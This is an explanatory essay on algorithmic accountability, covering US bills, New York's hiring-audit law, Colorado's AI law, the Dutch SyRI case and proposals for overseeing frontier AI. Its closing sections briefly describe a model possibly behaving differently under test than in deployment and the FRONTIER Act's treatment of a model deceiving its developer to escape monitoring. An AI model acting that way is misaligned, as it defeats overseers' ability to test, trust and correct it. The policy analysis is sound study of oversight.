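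The comparison with medicine also leaves out that US law requires device makers to keep those files and that government inspectors can demand to see them, which is much of what makes the files useful. An internal AI auditor reports mainly to colleagues, and the company can ignore the report or get rid of the auditor. Google forced out Timnit Gebru, one of the paper's authors, in December 2020 after a dispute over a different paper on the risks of large language models, although the company called it a resignation. It fired another author, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Raji and colleagues present internal audits as a complement to external accountability, which seems right.

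### Four versions of a bill

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would turn self-assessment into a legal duty. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke, all Democrats, introduced it in April 2019 and rewrote it substantially in 2022. Every version directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, to write rules requiring companies to carry out impact assessments. These are documented studies of an automated decision system's effects on people. The rewrite made these changes:

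| | 2019 bill | 2022 bill and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over $50 million in annual receipts, or data on over a million people or devices, or any data broker | Similar thresholds for companies that use algorithms in critical decisions; from $5 million in receipts for their suppliers |
| Systems | "High-risk" systems, defined partly by the data they use | Systems used in "critical decisions" about jobs, housing, credit, healthcare and similar matters |
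| Outside consultation | "If reasonably possible" | "To the extent possible", recording any advice rejected and why |
| Faults | Reasonably address them | Attempt to remove or reduce likely serious harms, and document those left alone |
| Reports to the FTC | None required | A summary before launch and every year afterwards |
| Publication | At the company's discretion | A few facts in a public repository; the rest at the company's discretion |

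Replacing "high-risk" systems with "critical decisions" changed the bills' test for coverage. The 2019 definition could cover a system because it handled sensitive data, even if nobody used it for anything important. The later definition starts with the decision's effect on a person's life.

The public repository would contain less information than companies give the FTC. Under the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, the summary sent to the FTC has to include test results and any differences in performance by race, sex, age and other characteristics. On performance, the public entry has to include only the *type* of measure the company used. It also has to include facts such as the company's name, the decision involved, the data sources and a link for contesting a decision. The FTC would also publish an annual report, but with aggregated statistics and anonymised lessons.

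Companies must do each part of the assessment only "to the extent possible" and may document the parts they found infeasible. The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section*, a guide from U.S. Senator Baldwin's office, explains that nobody had yet settled what counts as "good enough". That is a fair reason for flexibility in a new field, but the wording gives plenty of excuses to a company that wants to do little. The enforcement provisions are firmer. The FTC could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices, state attorneys general could sue, and the FTC would get a technology bureau of at least 50 people and 25 more enforcement staff.

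The 2023 bill and the Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* kept the 2022 scheme almost unchanged. The 2025 bill defines an automated decision system in exactly the same words as the 2022 guide, as one whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". This definition is broad enough to include a chatbot that an employer uses to rank applicants, which may be why the sponsors did not change it after ChatGPT appeared.

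The bill would also be slow to take effect. The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would come into force two years after that. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, companies might have had no duties under it until December 2030.

None of the four versions has become law. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), which tracks the Senate bill, S. 2164, showed no action by early September 2026 after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on 25 June 2025. LegiScan's page for the House version, H.R. 5511, showed none by the end of August 2026 after that bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 19 September 2025. Both bills appear to still be in committee in December 2026, and they will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. S. 2164 has eight sponsors, compared with 12 for the 2023 Senate bill, and H.R. 5511 has 31.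 All of them are Democrats.

### One hiring algorithm under two bills

Suppose a retailer with $2 billion in annual receipts buys software to score job applications. The supplier has receipts of $8 million, holds data on 200,000 people and does not trade in data. In testing, the software recommends 40% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants for interviews.

Under the 2019 bill, the retailer must assess the software, because it predicts people's performance at work and affects whether they get a job. The supplier is too small to have any duties, even though it built the model and has the training data. The retailer must consider the training data but may struggle to get it. If the retailer finds the gap between 40% and 25%, it must reasonably address the problem, but it doesn't have to tell the FTC, the applicants or anybody else.

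The 2025 bill covers both companies. The retailer must tell the supplier that it is a covered company, and each must assess the software. The retailer must also describe how it previously chose applicants, including any known faults, so its assessment should show whether the software is worse than the recruiters it replaces. It must send the FTC a summary before using the software and another every year, and keep its records for three years after it stops using the software. It must try to close the gap or document its reasons for leaving it.

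So the regulator would learn about the 40% and the 25%. A rejected applicant who looked up the retailer in the repository would learn that it used software in hiring and roughly how it measured performance, but might not learn those two figures, which could matter in a discrimination claim.

### Did the bills come from journalism?

When Wyden (2019) introduced the first bill in the Senate, he said that "a flood of news reports and investigations" was revealing faulty algorithms. The sponsors' summary of the 2022 bill cited an investigation by The Markup (*Markup Mortgage Industry Investigation Cited in Support of Algorithmic Accountability Bill*, 2022). Working with the Associated Press, The Markup had found that people of colour who applied for mortgages in 2019 were 40% to 80% more likely to be turned down than white applicants with similar finances.

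The summary described this as an investigation of "poorly designed mortgage-approval algorithms", which goes further than the statistics support. The statistics measured lenders' decisions, and industry groups objected that they left out credit scores, which are not public. The reporters' evidence about software came mostly from interviews with experts. A mandatory assessment could help, since a lender has the credit scores and could test whether they explain the gap.

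The 2023 and 2025 bills would give reporters a small role by requiring companies to train their staff using, among other things, relevant publications by "advocates, journalists, and academics".

None of this establishes a direct link to Diakopoulos. Wyden's floor statement, the guide to the 2022 bill, and the 2023 and 2025 texts don't mention him. The shared phrase is weak evidence, because policy groups were also using it by 2019. The documents support a looser connection, in that the sponsors were responding to the kind of reporting he had encouraged and proposed a remedy similar to the one he had suggested in 2016.

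### Objections and replies

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposed the 2019 bill. Its paper *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (New, 2019) argued that a harmful decision is equally harmful whether a person or a program makes it, so Congress should regulate all high-risk decisions or none. It also criticized the bill for exempting small companies, giving no guidance on whether every software update needed a new assessment, and defining high risk too broadly. Under that definition, a clothing shop that used data on customers' gender to allocate floor space might have had to file an assessment. The paper recommended that companies publish their assessments with trade secrets removed, so that groups such as Consumer Reports could interpret them for the public.

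The 2022 rewrite dealt with several of these points, whether or not New prompted the changes. Under it, the shop's floor plan no longer counts as a critical decision, small suppliers have duties, and the FTC must consider which tests are possible at each stage of development. The rewrite improved publication only slightly.

The comparison with human decisions is harder to answer. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases too, and nobody required an impact assessment of them. *Support for the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (Office of U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, 2022), a collection of endorsements, includes a statement from the housing group JustFix that suggests a partial answer, though it doesn't reply to New directly. JustFix says that three or four companies control tenant screening and that their software sometimes confuses people who share a common name. A careless landlord's mistake can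 deny someone one flat, while the same mistake in a widely used database can affect that person's applications to many landlords. This justifies extra scrutiny of widely used systems, but it is a weaker reason to regulate one company's in-house tool more strictly than the manager it replaced.

New would have made assessment voluntary. A company that did an assessment to the FTC's standard would get a presumption of good faith and perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix a problem before the FTC acted. This would reward companies for looking for problems, but a company confident that it wouldn't be caught could still choose not to. Even the bill's supporters did not think assessment was enough. The civil rights group Color of Change called companies' own audits "a first step". Some endorsements of the bill came from firms that could gain business from it, such as the auditing company Parity AI.

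### New York City's test of compulsory audits

New York City has supplied some evidence on whether compulsory assessment changes what companies do. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law is stricter than the federal bill in requiring that the auditor be independent and the figures be public.

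The main figure is the impact ratio. An auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. With the retailer's software, the ratio for Black applicants would be 25% divided by 40%, or 0.625. For tools that produce a score, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

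The ratio also measures only one kind of fault. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, because it would select every group at about the same rate, but it would be useless for finding good employees. The ratio does not show whether the tool wrongly rejects qualified people in one group more often than in another, which was ProPublica's concern with COMPAS. Cen and Alur point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some periods from the historical data if they disclose the choice.

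In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues measured compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports (under 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, has one that it considers exempt, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

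Almost all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. That might mean the tools were fair, or that the audits persuaded employers to fix or drop the bad ones. It might equally mean that employers with poor results decided they were exempt. The sample doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is not good evidence that the law has reduced discrimination.

The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city did little to check whether companies complied. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints and received two in the law's first two years. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. Complaints probably could not have worked as the main check, since applicants who never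 learn that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

New York's experience shows where the federal bill might fail, though it is a poor test of how a well-enforced law would work. The bill's definition is broader, so an employer could not escape the law merely by having a recruiter weigh the score alongside other factors. The FTC would also receive reports without waiting for complaints, but someone would still have to identify the companies that had not filed.

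### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado went further than New York in 2024 by passing a broad AI law that required risk management, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law never took effect. Legislators delayed it twice, Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). In May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Nixon Peabody, quoted by Machine Herald (2026), concluded that the new law eliminates the impact assessments.

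The replacement relies instead on the people whom a decision affects. A company must tell them that it is using the technology. According to a Chinese-language report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), if the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain it and the technology's part in it. They can also correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation first. These rights could help someone whom the software has confused with another person, but they are much less useful against a pattern such as the retailer's 40% and 25%, because each applicant sees only one decision.

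It is unclear when enforcement will begin. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described it as suspended because of xAI's lawsuit, although the court order that Scace reported concerned the 2024 law. The attorney general's draft rules, published in August with a hearing set for 26 October, also raise the problem of scope that arose in New York. The new law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general asked for comments on both a low and a high threshold for material influence.

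## Answering to a body with power, and the extension to frontier AI

Under New York's Local Law 144, an employer can publish a poor impact ratio and keep using its hiring software. Northpointe could reject ProPublica's findings about COMPAS and go on selling the program. Neither had to answer to anyone who could reject its explanation and penalise it. On a stricter view, accountability requires a body with that power, and neither exposure by reporters nor assessment by the operator can replace it.

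### Actor, forum and consequences

This view draws on Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In 2007 he described accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can be a person or a body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In a criminal trial, the defendant is the actor and the judge or jury is the forum. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, finds the same pattern in private life. Someone who learns that a friend has passed on a secret can demand an explanation and, if it isn't good enough, end the friendship.

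Consequences matter because the operators with the most to hide gain the most from silence, as may have happened with New York's hiring audits. A penalty for refusing to answer makes silence less attractive, and the threat of one can restrain a company before it harms anyone.

*What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) did much to bring Bovens's model into the study of algorithms. Wieringa collected 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018, chose 93 as the core, and sorted their arguments under five headings: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the content of the explanation and the consequences. The review uses the model to arrange the literature, so it can't show that the model is right, but it turns a vague demand for accountability into answerable questions. Even identifying the actor takes some work, since different people may design,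 buy and use the same system and owe explanations to different forums.

Johnson complains that the debate has focused on one obstacle, opacity, and one remedy, transparency. When a bridge collapses, publishing the blueprints doesn't settle who is to blame. Investigators might find that a beam failed, then ask whether the manufacturer, the designer or the installer departed from the standards of their trade. People who build algorithms have few agreed standards for choosing data or deciding when a model is accurate enough, so a forum could read all the code and still have little to judge it against. Publishing Northpointe's formula, for instance, would not have settled the argument over which standard of fairness COMPAS should meet.

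Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford had already listed ten limits of transparency in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018). One is that disclosure achieves little when it isn't connected to power. If an organisation carries on as before once the facts are out, the public may just become more cynical. Another limit is that an organisation can hide what matters in a mass of disclosures.

Reporters can answer that bad publicity is a consequence. Johnson agrees, counting the press among the groups that can act as forums, and boycotts and negative publicity among the penalties a forum can impose. In Johnson's account, demanding an explanation can even help create the duty to give one when the actor at first denies owing it. Microsoft and Google responded to Diakopoulos's autocomplete story, though no law required them to. But publicity hurts a company only when it reaches people whose business the company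 needs. Defendants scored by COMPAS can't switch to a competitor the way an annoyed Bing user can switch to Google, because the county is the customer.

### The SyRI case

The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI (System Risk Indication) had to face almost every kind of forum in turn. Municipalities used it between 2015 and 2019. It combined government records on work, tax, debts, housing, education and much else to pick out people for investigation, and only in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods". (It was separate from Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's own models.)

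| Forum | What the state had to explain | What the forum could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Authority and Council of State | Why the proposed law was proportionate and no less intrusive option would do | Advise against it | Both objected; the government made some changes and went ahead |
| Parliament, before launch | Why the country needed the law | Reject it | Both houses passed it without debate |
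| Coalition of civil society groups | How SyRI worked | Request documents, then sue | The state released some documents but withheld audit reports and privacy assessments |
| Press | Whether SyRI worked and was fair | Publicise the answers | *De Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not detected a single case of fraud |
| District court in The Hague | Whether the law balanced fraud prevention against privacy | Strike down the law | It ruled the SyRI legislation non-binding |

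The coalition sued in March 2018. Its plaintiffs included two well-known writers, partly so that the writers could argue the case on television. The state described SyRI as a simple decision tree that looked for discrepancies in data, but the court could not verify how the tree was built or what steps it contained.

On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It agreed that the state had good reason to use new technology against fraud. But the law gave too little information for people to check the risk model or defend themselves against its results. The government did not appeal.

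So the state lost without the court learning how the model worked. A reporter who can't inspect a model has to find another way to investigate it, whereas a court can count the secrecy against the operator. This strongly supports Bovens's view.

Formal power was not enough, however. Parliament had it but let the legislation through despite two sets of warnings. The coalition had very little formal power, but its lawsuit and the press coverage prompted members of parliament to start asking questions. Rotterdam's mayor cancelled a SyRI project in July 2019, after residents protested and before the court held its hearing. The court's ruling was also limited, because it tested the legislation rather than the software and left politicians to decide whether the state should want such a system at all.

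### From algorithms to frontier models

By then the vocabulary of algorithmic accountability had spread to AI in general. Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) starts from calls for transparent, fair and accountable algorithms and extends them to a framework for regulating AI systems. Engineers often keep a "human in the loop" to correct a machine. Rahwan wanted to put society in the loop by giving the people a system affects ways to negotiate its values and monitor whether it follows them. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published its *AI Accountability Policy Report*, which describes a chain from disclosure through independent evaluation to consequences that a regulator, a court or the market might impose. The chain is close to Bovens's model but adds the evaluator as a separate party.

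Much of this carries over to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Outsiders can test a public chatbot, its developer can publish safety results, and a law can name the company that has to answer for it. But choosing test inputs is much harder, since a chatbot accepts any text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word prompts. Nearly all are gibberish, but testers can try only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones.

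An AI model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a capable model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Johnson treats the Volkswagen scandal as an example of well-established accountability, because the company, its customers and its regulators all agreed that the company owed an explanation. No such consensus exists on what a developer owes the public when a model passes its tests and then misbehaves.

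Models that companies use internally before any release are even harder to investigate. They fit neither of Diakopoulos's two black-box cases, because outsiders can't see the inputs or outputs and may not know that the model exists. Its developer might use it for months to write code or help train its successor. Reporters can do little to investigate such a model without a leak. Only the company's staff, or outsiders with access granted by the company or required by law, can check it regularly.

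Timing also matters more for frontier models. Zimmermann, Di Rosa and Kim object that the public should help decide beforehand whether to use an algorithm at all, instead of relying on accountability after the harm. Johnson replies that such decisions set the standards for accountability, so the two work together. That seems right for hiring software, where a company can compensate a rejected applicant. It is less comforting for a catastrophe, because no company can pay for more damage than it is worth. A forum for frontier models would therefore need the power to step in early.

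### Who would answer to whom

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims, with secure access to confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could withstand deception. This would do much to solve the problem of internal models. The developer would explain itself to the auditor, but an auditor can't punish anyone, so customers, investors or governments would have to act on the findings.

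The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security asks for much less. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November 2026, but Google and Meta did not. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The companies would explain themselves largely to one another, and would face mainly embarrassment if they broke a promise.

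Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the government to have real power over companies like his. In September 2026, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next, and the government could block risky training. In Bovens's terms, the developers are the actors, the evaluators ask the questions, and the government passes judgement and can impose a serious consequence before any release.

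Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei's September essay that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he asked whether the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His suspicion is reasonable, but it applies more to who drafts the details than to a government veto over training, which is not self-policing. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for the November plan outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

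### The FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill with some of the same features, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

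The bill covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. To meet the definition, the incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition excludes nearly everything that earlier audits looked for, including the retailer's 40% and 25% figures. States could still regulate how employers and others use AI, but they could not impose new requirements on developers to make disclosures, undergo outside audits or report incidents related to catastrophic risk.

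A very large developer would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and its work would cover internal use. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the department at the same time, so the developer could not withhold a bad result. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate.

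The department would also receive a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and a report within 72 hours of any critical safety incident. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The developer could ask for a hearing and challenge a final order in court. Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. As written, these provisions fit Bovens's model of accountability in full, and they cover AI models that no outsider has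 used.

The bill's weak point is danger that isn't imminent. Suppose a verifier decides that a developer's safeguards are inadequate and recommends changes. The developer replies on time that it will make only a few of them, and the verifier objects. The bill has fines of up to $1 million a day for denying access, failing to report or breaking the developer's own framework, but no specific fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. The department's rules might close this gap, since the bill requires the department to set out when corrective action is mandatory, but the wording doesn't make clear how far those rules could bind a developer.

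The standard is also hard to apply. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has $20 billion in expected benefits and a verifier compares only averages. A 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability that precisely, and the people who would suffer the damage may not be the ones who get the benefits. Johnson's complaint about missing standards applies here.

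In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. Verifiers would have to show their independence from the AI industry, and they could lose their licences for missing a danger. But each developer would choose its own verifier, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The public would see a summary and a redacted report. Reporters got the COMPAS scores and the Amsterdam model through public-records laws, but the department's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

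Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill "the most promising legislative proposal to date" for frontier risks. He likes that it licenses verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law, because methods can then change as models do. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin praised the bill for sparing smaller companies. The legal research group LawAI had called the June draft behind the bill the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted stronger federal powers and narrower limits on state law. These disagreements are about how much power the forum should have and over whom, and none of the three objects to making frontier developers answer to one.

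In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee to take up the bill that month and add language on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that no AI bill that committees had worked on that summer had reached the House floor. Like the Algorithmic Accountability Act bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends unless it becomes law first.
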